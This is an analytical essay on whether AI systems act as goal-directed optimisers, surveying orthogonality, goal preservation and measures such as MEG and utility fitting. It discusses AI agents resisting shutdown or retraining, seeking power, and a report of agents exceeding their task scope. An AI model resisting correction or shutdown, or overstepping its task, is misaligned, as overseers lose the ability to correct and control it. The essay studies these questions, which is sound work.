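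Developers might select strongly for persistence. Suppose a job involves twenty obstacles, and an agent must overcome all of them to finish. An agent that overcomes each obstacle 90 per cent of the time finishes about 12 per cent of such jobs, while one that does so 99 per cent of the time finishes about 82 per cent. Developers who keep the agents that finish the most jobs will therefore keep the persistent ones, whether or not they care about persistence.

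Soares adds that the agent may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for, just as people invented birth control although evolution had selected them for passing on their genes. He also thinks an agent good at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

This last step is much less secure than the first. A reviewer of the post accepts the link between long tasks and wanting, but describes three ways to avoid the danger. An AI could want to finish its task but want more strongly to act with integrity. Developers might give it a desire to finish that doesn't extend to deceiving them. Or they could keep people in the loop instead of building AIs that pursue long tasks alone. Training might also teach an agent to respond differently to different obstacles. If trainers often interrupt it and reward it for stopping, they select for agents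 that work around a missing file but treat "stop" as the end of the job. It is an open question whether such agents would behave the same way in unfamiliar situations.

Some preliminary evidence suggests that persistence and similar traits matter for long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that strong performance depends on "persistence", "dexterity" and "adaptability", and uses simple tests of these to predict how well agents do on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. However, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. An agent can also persist at an assigned job without caring about the result once the job is over.

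Critics of Soares's post imagine a language model that is very good at answering "What should I do next to get X, given what has gone wrong?" Someone could connect it to a program that carries out its advice and then asks again. The combined system would keep pursuing X despite setbacks, but the model would help with Y just as readily. One reply in the discussion of the post is that models with suitable prompts and software around them do want things, and that wanting comes in degrees. That may be so, but if an AI wants whatever its latest prompt tells it to want, its operators can easily redirect it by changing the prompt.

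The argument from training would therefore be weaker if agents became excellent at long jobs, dropped them whenever their operators asked, and showed no common aim across jobs. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had gone well beyond the scope of their task. This evidence about goal pursuit does not depend on any theorem, though a single episode cannot show how general the agents' goals are.

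### Does "wanting" mean anything here?

Yudkowsky and Soares build their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a similar idea. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences at all.

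The vacuity objection would apply here too if all behaviour counted as steering, but *The Road to Wanting*, also on the book's website, denies that rocks steer, while allowing that thermostats and amoebas do. A rock rolls downhill until something stops it, and does nothing to get round a wall. The wired machine doesn't steer either, because it doesn't adjust when someone swaps the cables. Nor does Shah's twitching robot, unless we say it is steering the world towards twitches.

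That exception shows how the definition could become empty again. If we may choose the outcome after watching the system, even a rock would count as steering towards wherever it stops. To make a claim that could be false, we have to name the outcome first and then put obstacles in the way. It also helps to specify the obstacles.

| System | Outcome | Obstacle it overcomes | Obstacle it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
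| thermostat | a warm room | a cold night | someone unplugging it |
| chess program | checkmate | a clever reply from its opponent | someone closing the program |
| planning machine that prefers A | outcome A | swapped cables, once its model includes them; the off switch | anything missing from its model |

All three systems want something in the book's sense, but only the planning machine has any tendency to keep itself running. So the definition escapes the vacuity objection, but we cannot infer that a system will resist its operators just because it wants something. We would also need to know how wide a range of obstacles the system responds to.

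The book's claim that impressive AIs will tend to want things is also close to true by definition, if "impressive" means able to reach difficult outcomes despite obstacles. Soares called the connection "almost tautological" in his earlier post. The prediction that could prove wrong is that systems that overcome obstacles in their work will start to overcome the people supervising them. Evidence against it would be a series of increasingly capable agents that got better at overcoming obstacles in their work but showed no sign of overcoming their supervisors.

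### Can any intelligence have any goal?

Suppose an AI does pursue goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent AI to choose good ones. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any *final goal*, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi.

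Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could be superb at arranging his life around it. Bostrom accepts a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

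The thesis concerns what is possible. It does not imply that a real AI is likely to have a terrible goal, or that giving an AI the goal of our choice would be easy, as Bostrom says himself. Heylighen rejects the thesis because evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to serve survival, so that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may well explain how organisms came to have their values, but a machine with a different history could have different ones. Heylighen's argument is stronger against the assumption that we can predict a machine's goals without asking how it acquired its intelligence.

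We could test whether the thesis holds in practice by training capable systems on very different goals. If they all came to pursue the same goals as they grew more capable, intelligence and goals would not be independent in the way Bostrom claims.

### One kind of intelligence or two?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but the first only if "intelligence" means general, humanlike intelligence, and the second only if it means *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding means to given ends. If so, the conclusion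 that AI could wipe us out does not follow.

Müller and Cannon argue that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes the argument work. A chess program finds excellent moves but cannot reason about anything beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it needs electricity. People who can think beyond the game can also ask whether it is worth winning. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that it would be kinder to lose. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that can realise it will lose if someone turns it off, and ask why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between these two thoughts would be arbitrary.

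Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it may conclude that it would not be. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the program can agree that it would be bad and not care. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at rejecting false claims as well as accepting true ones, so it need not lead the program to share our view.

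*General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, takes the relevant ability to be achieving one's goals in general situations. This notion is both general and instrumental. Learning about electricity helps the program to win and wondering whether winning matters usually doesn't, so the line between them need not be arbitrary.

Häggström concedes, however, that the paperclip maximiser would give up its goal if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if anyone who knew them would have to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not claim to know. Even if they are, we might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour our survival. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires turning matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, which might not include us.

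Müller and Cannon have shown that the orthogonality thesis by itself supports little of the argument for AI risk. Häggström has shown that an agent could be clever enough to be dangerous and still have no interest in ethics. Whether developers will build such an agent depends on what their training methods produce, a question outside the scope of both papers.

### Would an agent let its goals change?

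Bostrom and other classical writers expect an agent to protect its final goals. Suppose the planning machine's operators intend to swap the values it gives to A and C. After the swap, it would bring about C, which it now values at 1, instead of A, which it now values at 3. If it evaluates the swap by its present values, it will try to prevent it.

The argument has exceptions, some of which Bostrom lists. For example, an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, or because it wants to become the sort of agent that has certain values. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises it 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser adopts the new goal because it calculates that doing so will produce more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its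 Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that cases like this refute only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. A weaker version requires only that some suitable environment exist.

The woman at the machine is harder to explain this way, because she came to care about B without any bribe. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors put a similar case to Häggström, asking why a paperclip maximiser couldn't decide that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This repeats the redescription reply, which would make goal preservation true of every agent. Häggström grants that his answer is slightly circular, because it assumes the stable final goals he is defending.

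To make goal preservation a substantive claim, we have to specify the goal before the agent gets a chance to change it. It would then count against the claim if capable agents let their goal change with nothing to gain, even though they understood that the change would frustrate their present goal and could easily prevent it. People sometimes seem to do this. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that such a person might already want to become a parent who cares, but also grants that human goals can drift.

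Some researchers question the assumption that advanced AI will optimise for fixed goals. Such goals are extremely hard to write down. If a machine's utility function counts the paperclips it can see, the machine will lose utility whenever it looks away to make more. If the function counts paperclips in the machine's internal model of the world, its designers have to know how that model represents paperclips, and the function may stop working when the machine learns better concepts. So designers will probably have the machine learn its utility function from examples, and later experience could change that function.

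A learnt function could still be dangerous. It will contain mistakes, and a machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan tends to find them. Suppose the machine considers a thousand plans, none of them worth more than 5, and its function wrongly gives a worthless plan a score of 10. It will choose the worthless plan, and a more powerful search would find more such mistakes. Optimists hope that such a machine would merely become confused. Others reply that a mistaken utility function is still a utility function, and that a machine could pursue it very competently. The machine might also resist further training that would change what it had learnt.

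### Are agents that revise their values safer?

The critics of closed values may be right that capable agents revise what they care about, which would weaken the case for expecting an AI to guard one goal forever. But an agent willing to revise its values may still resist having others change them. A mathematician may welcome an argument that changes her idea of a good proof but refuse a pill that would make her love bad ones. An AI with open values might protect its way of revising them from its operators, just as a paperclip maximiser would protect its goal.

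The direction of the revisions also matters. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of switching from good values to bad, and the same chance of switching from bad to good. If it starts with good values, it has about a 68 per cent chance of having good values after fifty years. Over much longer periods, that chance approaches 50 per cent, whatever values it started with. If its designers could give it fixed values with a 90 per cent chance of being good, open values would be safer in the long run only if a switch from bad to good were more than nine times as likely as a switch from good to bad.

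Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. There might be no place to settle, a great many, or just one, as there would be if every intelligent agent discovered the same morality. If there were only a few, designers would have to find out which were good and start the AI near one of the good ones.

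People also disagree about whether an AI that acted on virtues would seek power. Sceptics say we know only one general way to turn intelligence into action, which is to predict the consequences of each option and choose the best. A programmer could instead write down what a loyal friend would do in each situation. The program would have no tendency to gather power unless someone wrote one in, but it would have no instructions for any situation the programmer had not foreseen.

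Defenders answer that virtue has always included practical wisdom, which involves predicting consequences, and that the difference is in how the agent uses its predictions. A machine built to report a room's temperature could, if it only minimised the gap between its report and the true temperature, write "20 degrees" and then heat the room to 20 degrees. An honest machine would report the thermometer's reading without adjusting the heating.

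A virtuous agent might still want more intelligence, money and computers, since these would usually help it to act well. But with the two-part score in The Gradient's essay, it would not tell a serious lie to get them. To test whether training can produce such an agent, researchers could offer an AI a great deal of influence in return for a small deception. If AIs trained to be honest accepted more often as they became better at planning, the sceptics would have the better case.

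## How can one test whether an AI system is an optimiser in a sense that could be false?

Offering an AI influence in return for a lie tests how it makes one kind of choice. To test more generally whether it is an optimiser, we need a claim about its goals that its behaviour could contradict. Researchers have proposed several such claims in the past decade and tested some on language models.

### When is a goal shorter than the behaviour?

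A utility function explains a machine's behaviour only if the function is shorter than a list of what the machine does. If a machine chooses between ten outcomes, two at a time, we can record its choices in 45 *bits*, or yes-or-no answers, one for each pair. If the choices fit a ranking, we can record the ranking instead. Ten outcomes have about 3.6 million possible rankings, so picking out one takes about 22 bits.

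| Outcomes | Bits needed to list the choices | Bits needed to give a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 |

A ranking also lets us predict choices. Once we have seen the machine choose A over B and B over C, we can expect it to choose A over C. The point-per-match function is longer than the list of choices, because it contains the whole list plus a rule for awarding points. So the claim that a ranking describes this machine more briefly than a list of its choices could be false, and it almost certainly is false if the machine chooses at random among ten outcomes.

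But a short description need not mention a goal. The shortest description of Shah's twitching robot is "twitch". Machines that make mistakes are also harder to describe briefly, because the description has to include both the machine's goal and how well the machine pursues it.

### Three planners, one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy, though not necessarily a good one. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They were thinking of an AI that learns what people want by watching them and has to allow for their mistakes.

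Suppose the machine with the off switch stays on and outputs a. At least three pairs fit its policy:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for an action that matches the policy, 0 for any other |
| takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for an action that matches the policy, 0 for any other |
| follows the policy whatever the reward is | 0 for every action |

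Watching the machine for longer would not help us choose between the three pairs, because all of them would fit even if we knew its whole policy.

One might hope that simplicity would pick out a sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each pair in the table is the policy with a few lines of code added, so it is about as short as a pair can be. Simplicity can't tell a pair from its opposite either, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs. Someone who wants to be happy and is fairly good at it behaves exactly like someone who wants to be miserable and is terrible at it. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language,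 since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer than those in the table. To separate a person's aims from her mistakes, we have to specify the size of every mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of the effect for each. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked about Allais's gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

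This matters for any AI meant to serve people by observing them. If an assistant knows nothing about how a person's choices relate to what she wants, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function she might have. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assistant needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from observation alone.

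The result supports the critics of closed values. When the woman at the machine pressed b, she may have wanted B, or she may have wanted A and pressed b by mistake. A defender who infers her utilities from her choices assumes that her choices match what she wants.

It is less of a problem for the arguments for AI risk. A machine that maximises a reward and a machine that minimises the negative of that reward behave identically in every situation, including when someone tries to switch them off, so operators who worry about resistance don't need to know which one they have. And if a machine's policy follows a simple goal, the shortest program for the policy will probably use that goal, even if we count the goal as part of the planner and set the reward to zero. We can therefore use simplicity to find a goal-like pattern in behaviour, but not to decide whether to call the pattern a preference.

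### Predicting better than chance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues used this idea to estimate the probability that an observed system is an "agent" rather than "just a device". According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Orseau's test gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent takes the best action apart from occasional random moves. Suppose each of a mouse's moves towards some cheese has a probability of 0.9 under the agent hypothesis and 0.5 under the device hypothesis. Ten such moves in a row multiply the odds that the mouse is an agent by 1.8^10, or about 357.

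MacDermott and colleagues propose a related measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour. The tester first picks a candidate utility function U. For each possible level of skill, the tester then builds a model agent that is as random as it can be while achieving that level. For a single decision among n options, the model chooses option d in situation s with probability

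$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, u(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, u(d',s)}}$$

where u(d, s) is the expected utility of the option and β stands for skill. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score of the real policy π is how much better the best of these models predicts it than random guessing does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

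When there are several decisions, the tester adds up their terms. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base-2 logarithms give an answer in bits.

Suppose a system has two options, worth 1 and 0, and takes the better one 90 per cent of the time. The model that predicts it best also takes the better one 90 per cent of the time, which requires e^β = 9, so β is about 2.2. The score is

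$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 + 1 \approx 0.53$$

| How often the system takes the better option | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

A system that never takes the better option gets the maximum score because β can be negative. This system is Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner, and it is as unlikely to be choosing by accident as a system that always takes the better option. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

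The measure can distinguish the wired machine from the planning machine. Suppose both are on, only a and b work, and before each run the engineers toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two cables. The planning machine detects the result of the toss and always brings about A, so it scores 1 for the goal of getting A rather than B. The wired machine always outputs a, gets A half the time and scores 0. If the engineers never swapped the cables, both machines would score 1. The test therefore needs circumstances that vary. The tester must also name the candidate goal without looking at what the machine did.

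If the candidate can be any utility function over histories, every deterministic policy gets the top score. Under the point-per-match function, the action the policy prescribes is always the best one. As β grows without limit, the model's probability for that action approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0, so the score for each decision approaches the full log₂ n. For the machine with the off switch, this comes to log₂ 2 + log₂ 3, or about 2.58 bits, for each of the eighteen policies. The wired machine also gets full marks in the cable test, because the utility function can now reward outputting a. The score then measures only how predictable the machine is. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, and add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would tell us little.

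One way to make the claim falsifiable is to leave the system's own actions out of the candidate goals, for instance by allowing only functions of the state of the world. But the results still depend on which variables the tester includes. In one experiment, researchers simulated an agent that had to cross a small grid to a target without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. They scored how far it was optimising the reward they had written, and how far it was optimising the best-fitting function of its position that a small neural network could find. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the written reward fell, because many more policies succeed at an easy task. The score for the best-fitting function stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest target squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better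 than the reward it was maximising.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a later result only through some earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. An AI that wanted something next year, and could get it only by controlling certain computers tomorrow, would therefore appear strongly directed at the computers. This helps people detect power-seeking without guessing the distant goal, but they cannot learn from the test whether the AI wants the computers for their own sake.

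A critic of closed values could also use MEG. We could list the outcomes that the woman at the machine can tell apart on Monday and score her choices against every utility function over that list. If the score fell during the week as she found new things to care about, this would be evidence that the list was not closed. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a low score shows only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

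### Do language models have utilities?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

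They then gave every outcome x an average utility, written m with the subscript x below, and a variance v, chosen to make the following formula match the answers as closely as possible:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

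The claim that a utility function fits these models' choices could have been false. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, while the fitted function contains only 1,000 numbers, so it cannot simply copy the answers. It fitted larger models better than smaller ones. A system that answered at random would rank three outcomes in a circle one time in four, whereas the largest models did so less than one time in a hundred. Larger models' ratings of a gamble also came closer to the average of their ratings for its possible results.

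Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the utilities do more than fit the answers. They could estimate the utilities from activity inside the networks, and for larger models these estimates predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Neither finding shows that the model uses a utility when it answers, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

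The design also imposes two of the requirements that critics of closed values dispute. The researchers supplied the list of outcomes, and the models had no way to say that they did not rank two of them. Chang's drinker would have had to answer "A" or "B" about the coffee and the tea. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are becoming complete, but the model may only have become more decisive in its answers, without preferring either outcome.

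Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much a model's answers depend on the way researchers ask. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer in words instead of a number, often shifted a model's answers by more than a typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters, and their apparent preferences changed when they had to give reasons before a rating.

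Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

It is hard to say which answer is closer to the truth. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and people with a bias often deny it too. Chang's small-improvement test could help. If GPT-4o has no preference between ten lives in one country and ten in another, we could offer it ten in the first against eleven in the second. A model that values every life equally would choose the eleven. If GPT-4o still had no preference, but did prefer eleven lives to ten in the second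 country, no single ranking of these outcomes would fit its answers.

Khan and colleagues allow that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances, and they do not conclude that these methods are worthless. They also did not repeat the whole earlier study. The low rate of circular preferences could still hold if researchers ask every question in the same way. But a utility function that changes with the number of points on a scale would be little use for predicting what a model will do outside the survey.

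The results on power and on changing values matter most for the arguments about AI risk. Larger models gave lower ratings than smaller models did to outcomes in which AIs gain power by force. But they were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, which is what Bostrom would expect of an agent that protects its goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that the models resist attempts to change them. A model can give an outcome a low rating in a questionnaire without acting to prevent it.

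### Can't do it, or doesn't try?

Observing what models do avoids some of the problems with questionnaires, but an agent that fails to reach a goal may simply lack the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues therefore define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. They measure each ability separately, then work out how well the model could do on a larger task that combines them, and compare this with how well it actually does.

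If a model succeeds at each of a task's three steps 90 per cent of the time when it does them separately, it should complete the whole task about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). If it completes the task only half the time, lack of ability does not explain the whole shortfall. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

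Such a shortfall is evidence against the view that training automatically produces thorough maximisers. But it need not mean that a model is unwilling, because combining several steps may be a skill that the model lacks. The researchers also chose the goal of each task, so a model could use all its abilities on every task without having goals of its own, or hold back because it had a goal that conflicted with the task.

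Changing an agent's environment is another way to separate ability from direction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this in ways that made the agent's task no harder. The agent coped with the changes, as it should if the goal explained its behaviour. It also managed tasks in which it had to reach one goal before another. However, its behaviour was affected by cues that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task. An agent pursuing only its assigned goal would have ignored them, so the claim that this agent pursued only that goal failed part of the test.

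### Do a model's mistakes serve a goal?

An AI that pursued the wrong goal would go wrong in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore measured how consistent models' errors are. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct result, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose three programming agents each try many times to write code that passes two automatic tests. We score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and average the scores over the two tests.

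| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always passes the first test, never the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| passes each test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| passes each test 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first agent always fails in the same way, as it would if it were pursuing a different goal. The second fails unpredictably. The third makes by far the fewest errors but is the most incoherent, so a high incoherence figure does not mean that a system is unreliable.

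Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. This was partly because they reasoned longer about harder problems. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, even though longer attempts were about as successful as shorter ones.

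Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent or more so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a function step by step. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

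Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a wrong goal. This counts against the classical picture of a coherent maximiser, and against Grace's suggestion that systems face pressure to become more coherent as they improve. But the inference calls for caution, because it draws on tasks where the researchers could state the right answer exactly. They also warn that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable and its other errors shrink.

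Variance can also fall. Averaging a model's answers over ten attempts cuts the variance to about a tenth without affecting the bias. An agent that acts in the world usually cannot attempt the same step ten times, but it may be able to notice and correct its mistakes. Developers who select agents for finishing long jobs have a strong incentive to encourage such correction.

An agent with a consistent goal can also produce varied results. An agent whose goal was to do as little work as possible might fail different tests on each attempt but avoid the same amount of work every time. As with MEG, researchers can miss a goal if they measure the wrong variable.

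These findings are a problem for critics who think that AI can only optimise. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not optimisers until training makes them act like optimisers, and that this takes considerable effort. But incoherence also differs from the openness that the critics value. The woman at the machine changed her mind because of something she noticed in B. If we reran her afternoon many times and she noticed it only sometimes, her choices would add to the variance just as coin tosses would. To tell the difference, we would have to check whether her new preference lasted and whether it depended on what she had noticed.

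All the models in these studies date from 2026 or earlier, and most of the named ones from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released much more capable systems, and their figures could be quite different.

### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

Each of these tests requires somebody to choose what to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measurement of agency can avoid this. They start from the view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a further commitment to decide whether a system meets any of these conditions, and that these commitments together form a *reference frame*.

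If someone explores a room with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the room. We can call a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees broken, or say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees and that it achieves this perfectly. A fixed policy adapts to its surroundings if we count any change in its output as adaptation, but not if we count only changes to the policy itself.

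According to the argument about goals, which extends the vacuity objection, we need some additional principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. But a test can still have a definite result once we agree on its terms, just as a car's speed can be measured once we choose a frame of reference. If we agree to swap the cables at random and score the machines for getting A, the planning machine scores 1 and the wired machine scores 0, no matter who calculates the scores.

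Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. That seems too strong, because some frames give better predictions than others, and they suggest predictive power as a possible way to choose. Saying that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, for example, predicts nothing that we couldn't already predict from gravity.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, the mouse's cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole then behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. MEG would detect no goal here, but MacDermott and colleagues would reply that MEG measures evidence of a goal and this situation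 provides none.

Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about detail is more serious, because every goal has more specific versions that fit the same behaviour. MacDermott's best-fitting function, for example, rewarded fewer squares than the real one. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow? We can investigate many of these questions by experiment, for instance by swapping the cheese for a different kind or feeding the mouse first. Each experiment can rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal, though we may never reach a complete one.

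Optimisation is harder to test for when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing. The calculations soon become too large to do in full. This limits what we can conclude from tests on a single agent, since AI systems increasingly work with people and one another.

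Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, accepts that MEG shows only that some goal fits an agent's behaviour, not which goal is really the agent's. But he thinks the arguments for AI risk can hold despite this uncertainty. If people can override the agent at any time, he argues, that lowers its chance of achieving almost any goal that requires it to keep running. We would then not need to know the agent's goal to conclude that it has some reason to make an override less likely.

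Clark is right that the exact goal may not matter, but the type of goal does. The wired machine perfectly fits a goal about its own outputs, and a machine that values obeying its off switch loses nothing when somebody uses the switch. His argument applies only to agents with complete preferences that treat their goals as settled and see no value in correction. He says that it doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, and that under certain conditions an agent unsure of its goals would rather defer to people. The woman at the machine might have incomplete preferences and also be unsure of her goals, in which case the argument wouldn't apply to her.

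A test relevant to risk would therefore have to show that a system's goals are dangerous. Researchers could give an agent a long job and announce a shutdown, sometimes before it has finished and sometimes afterwards, while leaving it an easy way to delay. If the agent cares only about finishing the job, it should delay the early shutdowns and have no reason to delay the late ones. An agent that delayed both would seem to want something besides finishing the job, perhaps to keep running. If it accepted both, the goal of finishing the job would fail to predict its response to shutdown, even if that goal predicted the rest of its behaviour.
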